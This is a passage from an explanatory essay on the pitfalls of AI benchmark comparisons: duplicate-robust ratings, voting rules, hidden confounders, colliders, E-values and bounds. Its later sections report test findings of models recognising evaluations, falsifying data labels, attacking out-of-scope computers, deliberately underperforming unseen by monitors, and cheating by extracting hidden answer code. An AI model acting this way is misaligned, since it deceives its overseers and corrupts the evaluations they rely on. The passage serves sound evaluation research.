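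The guarantee also covers only exact copies. Suppose someone adds a near-copy of task 2 on which both systems score 0.01 lower. The task player moves the original's entire weight of 4/7 to the near-copy, and both ratings fall slightly, to about 0.609. The effect on ratings can be much larger. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three systems in which a tiny change in the results breaks a three-way tie and lowers one system's rating by 1.5 in log-odds.

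### A game with three players

Each result on a leaderboard like Arena's depends on a prompt and two models, which doesn't fit a game between one system and one task. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a game with three players. One picks a prompt, a "king" picks a model, and a "rebel" picks a model to challenge it.

The king's payoff runs from −1 to 1, depending on how strongly a judge prefers the king's model on that prompt. The rebel gets the opposite, but always loses 1 point for picking the same model as the king. The prompt player gets the size of the difference between the two models, whichever one wins, so it prefers prompts that separate them. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose on average by always picking it while the other two players keep their equilibrium strategies.

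All equilibria of Balduzzi and colleagues' game give the task player's opponent the same expected score. But a three-player game can have many equilibria with different payoffs and ratings, just as it is stable for everyone to drive on the left or everyone to drive on the right. Liu and colleagues computed 128 equilibria of their three-player game, each with different ratings, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

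Choosing by ordinary entropy would bring back the problem of duplicates. Suppose that a player can pick A or either of two copies of B, with probabilities x_A, x_B1 and x_B2. One common measure of how evenly the player spreads these choices is

1 − x_A² − x_B1² − x_B2²

This is highest when each option has a probability of 1/3, which gives B two thirds of the total. Liu and colleagues use a similarity-aware measure called affinity entropy. With exact copies, the version in their experiments simplifies to

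1 − x_A² − (x_B1 + x_B2)²

The measure adds the copies' probabilities together before squaring, so it is highest when A has one half and the two copies of B share the other half. Options that are similar but not identical count as partial copies, depending on how close their payoffs are. Liu and colleagues start from the most even probabilities by this measure, then make the players respond more and more strongly to their payoffs until the probabilities settle at an equilibrium.

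### Testing the ratings with hostile duplicates

Liu and colleagues tested their ratings on 500 prompts and 17 language models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on each prompt, four times in each order. Without duplicates, the new rankings were close to Elo's, with a few models moving one or two places.

The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. The model had ranked first, but 250 copies were enough to move it well down the Elo ranking. It stayed first under their equilibrium ratings even with 500 copies. When they used ordinary entropy to choose the equilibrium, the ratings were no longer invariant to copies, so the similarity-aware measure was necessary. They also tried up to 1,000 near-copies, made by adding small random changes to the payoffs. The equilibrium rankings changed gradually, while the Elo rankings became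 increasingly skewed.

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers and also ranked first. Liu and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, warn that it may have favored its own answers and caution against treating the ranking as an objective assessment of the models. This possible bias doesn't undermine the test of invariance, because adding the copies didn't change the judgments on the original prompts.

Duplicates may also influence what developers build. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues described each prompt as a mixture of separate skills and each model as a set of skill levels. At every step, they added a new model that ranked first under the rating method. Under Elo, the new models increasingly specialised in the skill that was most common among the prompts. If skill 1 makes up 40% of the average prompt and skill 2 makes up 20%, improving skill 1 by one point raises a model's average result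 twice as much as improving skill 2 by one point. The specialisation became worse when they added new prompts that, on average, separated the models well.

Under the equilibrium ratings, models improved across a wider range of skills. Once the leading models were similar at one skill, prompts about another skill separated them better and gained weight. The simulation ran 32 times, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the simulated developers cared only about their rating and could improve any skill equally easily, so the result is better evidence of an incentive than of how real companies behave.

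Elo can still work well when nobody floods the test with copies. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for recovering a known ranking from as few results as possible. Elo was consistently reliable despite its theoretical weaknesses, although a newer voting-based method did significantly better on Atari data. The study's Elo methods drew tasks evenly at random from a fixed set, a much easier setting than one with hostile duplicates.

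### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues avoid having to choose an equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate their choices but none would gain by committing to a single option instead. For each option, they calculate how much a player would gain by switching to it. They look for an equilibrium that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, fix the gains that can't go any lower, and repeat for the rest. Several equilibria may remain, but they all produce the same gains, which are the ratings.

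Deviation ratings do not change when exact copies are added, however many players the game has. In the two-player game between systems and tasks, they equal the Nash averages minus a constant. If one system matches or beats another everywhere, it never receives a lower rating.

Four models, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tied for first place on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 language-model tasks. Each was strong on a different task, such as generating code for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and summarising for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Marris and colleagues consider the tie appropriate, because ranking models with different strengths requires an assumption about which strengths matter. That is also a reasonable defence of the tie between A and B, though it won't help a buyer who has to choose one of them.

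### Weights for near-duplicates

Most repetition in benchmarks is inexact. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, weight tasks by how far apart they are, using a measure of distance that the evaluator supplies. They want the weights to meet these conditions:

- Every task gets some weight.
- Tasks in symmetrical positions get equal weights.
- Tasks that are almost identical get almost equal weights.
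- Moving the tasks slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of a task has almost no effect on the weights of tasks beyond a chosen distance.

Full invariance would also require a group of near-copies to get almost exactly the same total weight as a single task in their place. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove by example that this conflicts with symmetry and equal treatment of near-identical tasks.

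Suppose task O is far from a tight group of three tasks, U, V and W. If the group were a single task, symmetry would give it and O half the weight each. Full invariance to duplicates therefore gives the group about half the weight, however many tasks it contains.

Now suppose that V and W are much closer to each other than to U. Under full invariance, V and W count as copies of one task, which splits the group's half of the weight equally with U. So U gets about 1/4, while V and W get about 1/8 each. But the whole group can be as tight as we like, so U can have twice V's weight even when the two are almost identical, which breaks the rule of equal treatment. If the three tasks were equally far apart, symmetry would give each of them about 1/6, so a tiny movement within the group could change U's weight from about 1/4 to 1/6.

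Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep equal treatment and give up full invariance. They represent tasks as points in space. Every location within a distance r of at least one task carries one vote, split equally among all the tasks within that distance. A task's weight is its share of all the votes. An exact copy sits at the same point as the original, so it adds no votes and only divides the existing ones further.

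For example, if three tasks are on a line at positions 0, 1 and 5, with r = 1, the first two are close enough to share some votes.

| Position | Weight before copying | Weight after adding a copy at 0 | Equal weights after adding the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all copies) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Adding the copy slightly lowers the neighbouring task's weight and doesn't change the distant task's. If every task had equal weight, adding the copy would have lowered both. In general, an exact copy can affect only the weights of tasks within 2r of it.

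The evaluator also has to choose r. If r is less than half the distance between the two closest tasks, no votes overlap and every task gets the same weight. If r is very large compared with the distances between tasks on a line, most locations are near all of them, and the weights again become almost equal. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that averaging the weights over a range of radii preserves the five conditions. Exact calculation becomes impractical with many tasks, but random sampling gives a good approximation. They also show that an earlier weighting method, from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), can give very different weights to tasks that are close together.

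### Whether repetition is a sign of importance

Lanctot and colleagues (2023) object that if a scoring rule ignores copies of a task, an evaluator can't repeat an important task to give it more weight. If three quarters of a company's work is like task 2 in the example above, B is the better choice by 0.65 to 0.525, and calling the two systems equal is a mistake.

A defender of invariance can reply that the number of copies often has little to do with importance. Benchmark makers may include many tasks of one type because they are easy to collect, and anyone can submit the same prompt to a public leaderboard many times. An evaluator who knows the target mix can reweight the tasks to match it. One who doesn't can use equilibrium weights, which nobody can change by adding exact copies. But there is no particular reason to expect those weights to match anyone's actual use, and Balduzzi and colleagues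 acknowledge that users may have good reason to disagree with the weights.

Lanctot and colleagues instead treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems, which are the candidates. Some voting rules are unaffected by clones, which are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. Under these rules, removing one of two clones does not change the outcome, except that the remaining clone may win in its place. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, traces this requirement to a 1987 paper by Tideman.

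This protects against copied systems but not against copied tasks. In Balduzzi and colleagues' example with three systems, A beats C on tasks 1 and 2 and loses on task 3, so A beats C overall by two votes to one. Adding two more copies of task 3 would make C win by three votes to two. Liu and colleagues point out that ignoring repeated votes would go against the purpose of voting, since an opinion that more people share should count for more. Whether repeated tasks should also count for more depends on how they got into the test.

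Clone-proof rules protect against copied systems, but Delemazure proves that, with four or more candidates, three well-known ones lose this guarantee as soon as the clones are imperfect. In data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating contests and small deliberating groups, however, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely it was that removing one would change the winner, especially under the clone-proof rules.

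*Vote'n'Rank*, by Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), offers the simpler option of sorting tasks into groups by hand and weighting the groups equally. A duplicate task can still change its group's result, but not the group's weight. The voting rule also affects the ranking. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, some rules ranked the human baseline as many as 13 places higher than a plain average did.

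### When a few tasks decide the result

Nash averaging can discard most of a test. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to AgentBench, where 25 language models had attempted eight kinds of task, such as using databases and solving puzzles. Web shopping got 86.5% of the weight, household tasks got 13.5%, and the other six got none. GPT-4 had come first on every task except web shopping, but under Nash averaging it tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

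These weights are equivalent to only about 1.3 equally weighted tasks, by the measure of concentration used above for SWE-bench Verified's repositories, so the ratings can be much noisier than a plain average. The task player also seeks low scores, so it will tend to put more weight on tasks where the leading systems were unlucky.

The ratings may also depend on which systems take part. For eight Atari programs, Nash averaging used only four of 54 games. After Lanctot and colleagues added a human and a program that played at random, it again used four games, but only one was the same. One program dropped out of the tie for first place, and the human joined the tie.

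The example with A and B shows how this can happen. Suppose a system C joins them, with scores of 0.3 on task 1 and 0.9 on task 2. The task player now has to limit the scores of A and C, which requires weights of 5/11 on task 1 and 6/11 on task 2. A and C tie at about 0.627, while B scores 0.609. A now ranks ahead of B, even though neither system's results have changed. Clone invariance doesn't prevent this because C isn't a copy of either system.

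Three-player games avoid part of the problem because their prompt or task player favors tasks on which models differ, rather than tasks on which they score low, so it has no particular reason to choose a task that every model fails. But Liu and colleagues found that a small subset of prompts still had a large influence on their ratings. Lanctot and colleagues' voting methods keep every task but ignore the size of score differences.

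### What counts as a copy

All these methods depend on some measure of similarity. The game-based methods treat two tasks as copies if the tested systems get the same results on both. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect any other difference between tasks. Two tasks may require different skills but look identical because each of today's systems happens to do equally well on both. A later system with only one of those skills would score differently on the two tasks, and the weights might then change.

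The problem is worse when each task is a single question marked right or wrong. Two systems can produce only four patterns of results on such a question, so a benchmark of 500 questions would contain at most four that are distinct by their results. If both systems failed even one question, the task player in Nash averaging could put all the weight on it and give both a rating of zero. Evaluators can avoid this by first averaging questions into larger tasks, such as one for each software repository. But duplicates within a task still affect its average, and someone has to decide which questions to group together.

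Scores also have to be comparable across tasks. On raw Atari scores, Nash averaging would put all the weight on the game *Skiing* because its scores are below −10,000. Researchers therefore rescale each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. If they use the lowest and highest scores in the data, adding a very weak or very strong player can change the scale.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer's weights can use a measure of distance that doesn't depend on the systems' results, but the evaluator must choose the measure, and that choice can change which tasks count as close. On ANLI, questions with similar text did not tend to have similar results, so some questions would count as near-copies under weights based on text but not under weights based on results.

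## Why these distortions cannot be fully removed

Berriaud and Wattenhofer's weights work only after someone has chosen a measure of distance. Most of the other corrections also depend on something that test results can't confirm. Stratifying logged requests by difficulty, for example, assumes that the requests sent to A and B don't differ in other ways that affect success.

The argument that such distortions can be limited but never fully removed has six premises. Each is enough to leave some distortion in the comparisons it applies to, so refuting one doesn't refute the argument.

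### Data can't rule out a hidden confounder

Suppose a company's log shows that system A succeeded on 60 of 100 requests and system B on 50 of 100. A may really be better by 10 points. But it is also possible that both systems succeed on 80% of routine requests and 30% of unusual ones, and that A received more of the routine ones:

| | Routine requests | Unusual requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
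| A | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 60 of 100 |
| B | 32 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 50 of 100 |

If nobody recorded which requests were routine, the log would look the same under both explanations. Recording this would settle this case, but there could still be some other unrecorded difference.

Random assignment is a good answer to this problem. If a coin flip decides which system gets each request, routine requests will split about evenly between A and B, and so will every other kind, including kinds nobody has thought of.

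But the coin flip doesn't balance conditions that come with the system. If A always runs through a more reliable provider, it has that advantage on every request it receives. The company can also randomise the provider and the scaffold, as in a crossed design. This removes confounding by those conditions, but not by any condition the company didn't think to vary.

### Nobody can randomise a finished model's training

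To measure the effect of one part of a model's training, an evaluator would need a second model that differs only in that part. Such pairs rarely exist, because developers usually change many things between one model and the next. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment improvements that range from the mix of training data to the grading of the model's work in later training.

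Even a developer with full access to two models may be unable to explain a difference between them. OpenAI tested how well its models follow instructions about their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It found that the increase correlated with better performance without written reasoning, but this doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

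Researchers can randomise training on a small scale. Singh's LeakScale experiment did this by training copies of a model on different private facts. But the results are hard to apply to another model. Even within that experiment, the largest effect of exposure was more than three times the smallest.

Running the experiment at several model sizes would help a developer estimate the effect on a larger model. If the effect were 2, 3 and 4 points for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, the developer might predict 5 points for a model with a trillion. But the largest model might memorise more from a single exposure, or it might already be able to solve the questions and have little to gain. Testing the prediction would require a second trillion-parameter model, trained identically except for one difference. A developer could pay to train one, but the comparison would measure the effect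 of only that difference.

### No set of problems is neutral

Even if two systems had the same training and ran under the same conditions, an evaluator would still have to choose the test problems. If the evaluator gave every possible problem equal weight, the no-free-lunch theorems would apply and all methods would tie.

For example, suppose a program is given the first two symbols of a three-symbol sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. One program, Repeat, always predicts the second symbol again. Another, Switch, always predicts the other symbol.

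| Sequence | Correct program |
|---|---|
| 000 | Repeat |
| 001 | Switch |
| 010 | Switch |
| 011 | Repeat |
| 100 | Repeat |
| 101 | Switch |
| 110 | Switch |
| 111 | Repeat |

Each program is right on four of the eight sequences. Any other program would also get four right, because for every sequence it predicts correctly, it mispredicts the one with the same first two symbols and the opposite ending.

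The theorems assume that the set includes all possible problems and that shuffling the problems would not change their probabilities. Giving every problem the same probability is the simplest way to meet the second condition. Hernández-Orallo replies that real problems meet neither condition. Physical laws and living things generate the problems that people face, so there is no reason to think that a problem and its opposite are equally likely. If the second symbol repeats in three quarters of real sequences, Repeat scores 75% and Switch scores 25%. But he notes that the possible advantage of one method over another seems to be very small for optimisation problems.

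One AI system can be better than another when the distribution of problems doesn't meet the conditions of the no-free-lunch theorems. But many distributions don't meet them, and different systems can do best under different ones, so this doesn't identify a neutral test. Hernández-Orallo mentions a "universal distribution", which gives less probability to problems that have no short description. Using it still requires choosing a language for the descriptions, and a company that processes invoices has no reason to test systems on that distribution.

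An evaluator could avoid weights by comparing each system's worst result, another option that Hernández-Orallo lists. In the earlier example with problem types X and Y, A's worst score is 50% and B's is 65%, so B ranks higher whatever the mix of the two types. But someone still has to decide which problems belong in the test, and, as with Nash averaging, one broken problem could give every system a score of zero. Counting only the worst result is also a strong judgment about what matters.

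Sampling problems from real use is better, but the evaluator has to decide whose use to sample and when. Use also depends on the systems, since people stop asking for what a system does badly and try new things when a better one appears. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) defines evaluation bias as a mismatch between the test data and the target population, so an evaluator has to specify that population before applying the definition.

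*DivLogicEval* (2025), a study of logical reasoning tests, acknowledges that nobody can measure such a mismatch exactly when the true distribution is unknown. Instead, it measures how far each test's frequency distribution is from that of Wikipedia text, arguing that the sentences in a logic test should be as varied as ordinary writing. Text that resembles Wikipedia could still contain the wrong mix of logic problems. But because the study states its reference and its reasons, a critic can propose a different reference and repeat the calculation. Evaluators should choose and defend a target mix in the same way.

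### Similarity has to be chosen

A target mix gives a share to each type of problem, so someone has to decide which problems are of the same type. Suppose a coding test has three equally large sets of tasks, with the following leads for A over B:

| Tasks | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Python bug fixes | +2 |
| Python features | −8 |
| Java bug fixes | +6 |

If the evaluator groups the tasks by programming language and weights the languages equally, A's lead is −3 on Python and +6 on Java, which averages to +1.5. If the evaluator groups them by kind of work, A's lead is +4 on bug fixes and −8 on features, which averages to −2. Both groupings are reasonable, but they put different systems ahead.

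Grouping the tasks by results doesn't avoid the choice, because the groups depend on which systems were tested. Berriaud and Wattenhofer proved that even with an agreed measure of similarity, no weighting can meet all the conditions one might want.

The evaluator could instead give each of the three sets its own share of the target mix, which makes the grouping irrelevant. This works if the tasks within each set are alike. If they aren't, the evaluator can keep dividing them, but the groups will eventually be too small to give reliable scores. The evaluator then has to judge that the remaining differences don't matter, and that judgement can be wrong, as it was for the chest X-rays on which better models tended to do worse.

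### Adjusting can add bias

Adjusting for every recorded variable can introduce new distortions. If one of the variables is a collider, meaning that two other variables both affect it, adjusting for it can create a link between those two where none existed.

Suppose that A and B each find the right approach to 50 of 100 tasks. They always succeed with the right approach and always fail without it. A hands in an answer every time, but B gives up on 40 of the 50 tasks where it has the wrong approach. Whether a system finishes a task therefore depends on both the system's readiness to give up and its approach to the task. An evaluator who wants to be fair compares only the 60 tasks that both systems finished:

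| | All tasks | Tasks both finished |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

The systems are equally good, but the adjustment gives B a 33-point lead because it removes most of B's failures. These figures are based on the assumption that A's successes are unrelated to B's. If both systems had found the right approach on the same 50 tasks, each would score 50 of 60 and there would be no bias.

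Wang and colleagues took a similar risk when they compared agents on the medical questions answered in every scaffold. They also reported how often the agents answered, so readers can see how much the comparison leaves out.

OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol at equal lengths of reasoning could have the same problem. Longer reasoning is harder for a model to control, so it makes sense to account for length. But the model determines the length, and in other tests in the same system card, Astra wrote much less than Sol at the same setting. If Astra usually writes less, the tasks on which it writes 1,000 tokens may be harder than the tasks on which Sol writes 1,000. A gap of 45 points is probably too large for this to explain, but adjusting for length doesn't guarantee a more accurate figure.

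Methods for handling clusters can also add bias. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) considers two models that sort 400 photographs of 40 people by deciding which pairs show the same person. To save work, an evaluator picks ten people at random and uses all their photographs. If each person has ten photographs, matching pairs make up 2.3% of all pairs in the full set but 9.1% in the sample, so the sample under-represents the pairs that could produce a false match.

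This can reverse a ranking by F-score, which combines the share of true matches that a model finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct. Suppose that model A finds 90% of the true matches but wrongly matches 1.5% of the non-matching pairs, while model B finds 70% and wrongly matches 0.3%. B has the higher F-score on the full set, 0.77 to 0.71, but A has the higher F-score on the sample, 0.88 to 0.81. An evaluator who notices this bias can correct it with an estimator that the paper describes.

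Adjusting only for variables fixed before the system started work, such as the difficulty of a request, would have prevented the mistake with unfinished tasks. But such a variable can still be a collider if one of its hidden causes affects the choice of system and another affects the outcome. Avoiding every collider requires knowing what causes what, and the data alone usually can't show that.

### A model may recognise the test

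A test is a good guide to real use only if a model behaves the same way in both. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined this for four models. They gave the models simulated work at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage.

Souly and colleagues found mentions of a possible test in 26.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cases without written reasoning and 36.3% of those with it. The figures for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. They found no mentions from GPT-5, but they could not see its reasoning, so its zero isn't comparable.

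More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Souly and colleagues built a scaffold that imitates Claude Code and ran it on ordinary tasks from the institute's work. The models could hardly distinguish the results from records of real use, and the best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they could still recognise the sabotage tests, often because the tasks themselves were unusually sensitive.

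Souly and colleagues think this kind of recognition may be unavoidable, but point out that it does no harm if the same tasks are equally common in real use, because the model would then be just as likely to treat a real task as a test. That argument doesn't apply to rare, high-stakes tasks, which safety researchers most want to test.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the testing company Apollo Research found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

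These rates measure only what a model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of six models to predict, better than chance, whether a prompt came from a test. It also finds that detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it are related but different, so a model that mentions tests more often isn't necessarily more affected by them.

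Some comparisons are hard to interpret because models can recognise that they are being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra looks far more honest, but Apollo doesn't consider its low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was in a test.

The bias could also go the other way. OpenAI's card describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra attacked computers outside its assigned targets. If Astra did so only when it had correctly concluded that those computers were simulated, the tests would make it look more dangerous than it is.

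Most of this evidence comes from safety tests, and a model has less obvious reason to treat a maths problem differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly without its monitors noticing, but only after researchers told it to. For ordinary tasks, a randomised trial in live use, such as Agent Arena's, largely avoids the problem because the work is real.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

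An evaluator who can't rule out a hidden confounder can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong the confounder would have to be to overturn the result. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, 2026) discusses two standard tools, the Cornfield inequality and the E-value.

The Cornfield inequality comes from the 1950s debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. A hidden cause, such as a hormone, could account for the entire difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

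In the log where A succeeded on 60% of requests and B on 50%, the ratio is only R = 1.2. The E-value also takes into account how strongly the hidden variable affects the outcome:

E = R + √(R(R − 1)) = 1.2 + √(1.2 × 0.2) ≈ 1.69

A hidden feature could therefore explain the whole lead if it were 1.69 times as common among A's requests and made success 1.69 times as likely. If one of these ratios is lower, the other has to be higher. In the example, routine requests were only 1.5 times as common among A's requests but 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

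The company can judge whether an E-value of 1.69 is large by comparing it with a confounder it has already measured. In the earlier log of 2,000 coding requests, hard requests were four times as common among A's requests as among B's, and easy requests were about twice as likely to succeed as hard ones. Both ratios exceed 1.69, so a hidden feature strong enough to explain a 10-point lead is quite plausible. If A had succeeded on 90% of requests and B on 20%, the E-value would be about 8.5, and a hidden explanation would be much less plausible.

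The E-value changes if the evaluator counts failures instead of successes. For success rates of 95% and 90%, it is 1.3 for successes and 3.4 for failures, so evaluators should state which one they use. The calculation above also ignores noise. With 100 requests for each system, a 10-point lead has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone could produce it.

The same reasoning applies to leaked questions. Suppose that A leads B by 6 points on a benchmark and that B saw none of the questions in training. If seeing a question in training raises the success rate on it by 10.7 points, the largest effect in Singh's experiment, A would have to have seen 56% of the questions for leaks to explain the lead. If the increase is 30 points, 20% would be enough.

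### Bounds on the answer

Sometimes an evaluator can give only a range for an unknown quantity. The conclusion then also becomes a range, whose ends are called bounds. In the example with problem types X and Y, A leads by 15 points on X and trails by 15 on Y. If X makes up a share x of actual use, A's lead is

15x − 15(1 − x) = 30x − 15

If x is known only to be between 30% and 70%, A's lead is between −6 and +6 points, so nobody can tell which system is better. The midpoint, zero, isn't a best estimate, because nothing in the calculation makes one value of x more likely than another.

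Running more problems of each type would make the estimates of the two 15-point leads more precise, but it would not narrow the range for x. A survey of actual use could narrow that range. If it showed that x is between 55% and 70%, A's lead would be between 1.5 and 6 points, so A would be ahead, though the exact lead would still be unknown. Noise in the scores would widen this range at both ends.

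Bounds can also replace the faulty comparison of finished tasks. B left 40 of its 100 tasks unfinished. Its score would be 50% if it had failed all of them and 90% if it had succeeded on all of them. A scores 50%, so B's lead is between 0 and 40 points. For a user who gets nothing from unfinished work, those tasks count as failures and the systems are equal.

Wide bounds on the gap between two systems can still rule out all but a tiny lead for one of them. Nobody has published GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the adapter that gave GPT-6 Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Sol's score can't be above 100%, so with the adapter Sol could lead by at most 0.1 points, while Astra could lead by as much as 99.9.

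### Reporting every defensible set-up

When there are several reasonable ways to run or score a test, an evaluator can report the result for each one. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, did this when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended greatly on how METR scored these attempts:

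| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the cheating attempts isn't neutral, because it selects results by the model's own behaviour. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The other two methods give rough bounds on what Sol could do honestly, since it might have failed or solved all the tasks it cheated on. The lower figure is still too high if some cheating went undetected.

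METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even so, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The model that ran Souly and colleagues' tests could rewind a conversation and try again, and it often did so after the tested model had become suspicious. Counting only the last attempt therefore understates suspicion, while checking for suspicion in any attempt gives the tested model more chances to show it. Souly and colleagues report both measures, along with the average over all attempts.

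This kind of reporting still requires judgement about which set-ups are defensible. An evaluator should list them before seeing the results, and leave out any that answer a different question. Counting wins across set-ups can also mislead. If system A wins with nine of ten scaffolds, but those nine are small variations on one design, the result is closer to a 1–1 tie than to a 9–1 win.

### Small enough to decide

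The six premises show that some distortion may always remain, but not that it is always large enough to matter. Suppose a company would switch from system B to system A if A led by at least 2 points. It measures a lead of 12 points and judges that the remaining bias is at most 5 points in either direction and the noise at most 3. A's true lead is then at least 12 − 5 − 3 = 4 points, so the company should switch. If the measured lead were 4 points, the true lead could be anywhere from −4 to +12, and the company would need better evidence.

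The same argument applies to every science that relies on observation, so it is not a good reason to dismiss benchmarks. Researchers never randomly assigned people to smoke for decades, but the difference in lung cancer rates between smokers and nonsmokers was too large for any plausible hidden cause to explain. Comparisons between leading AI systems are harder to settle because the gaps are often only a few points.

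The company's 5-point limit on bias is also an assumption that its data can't fully confirm. But it is easier to defend than assuming no bias, and anyone who disagrees can use a different limit. With a limit of 11 points, A's true lead could be as low as −2, and even a measured lead of 12 points would not justify switching.
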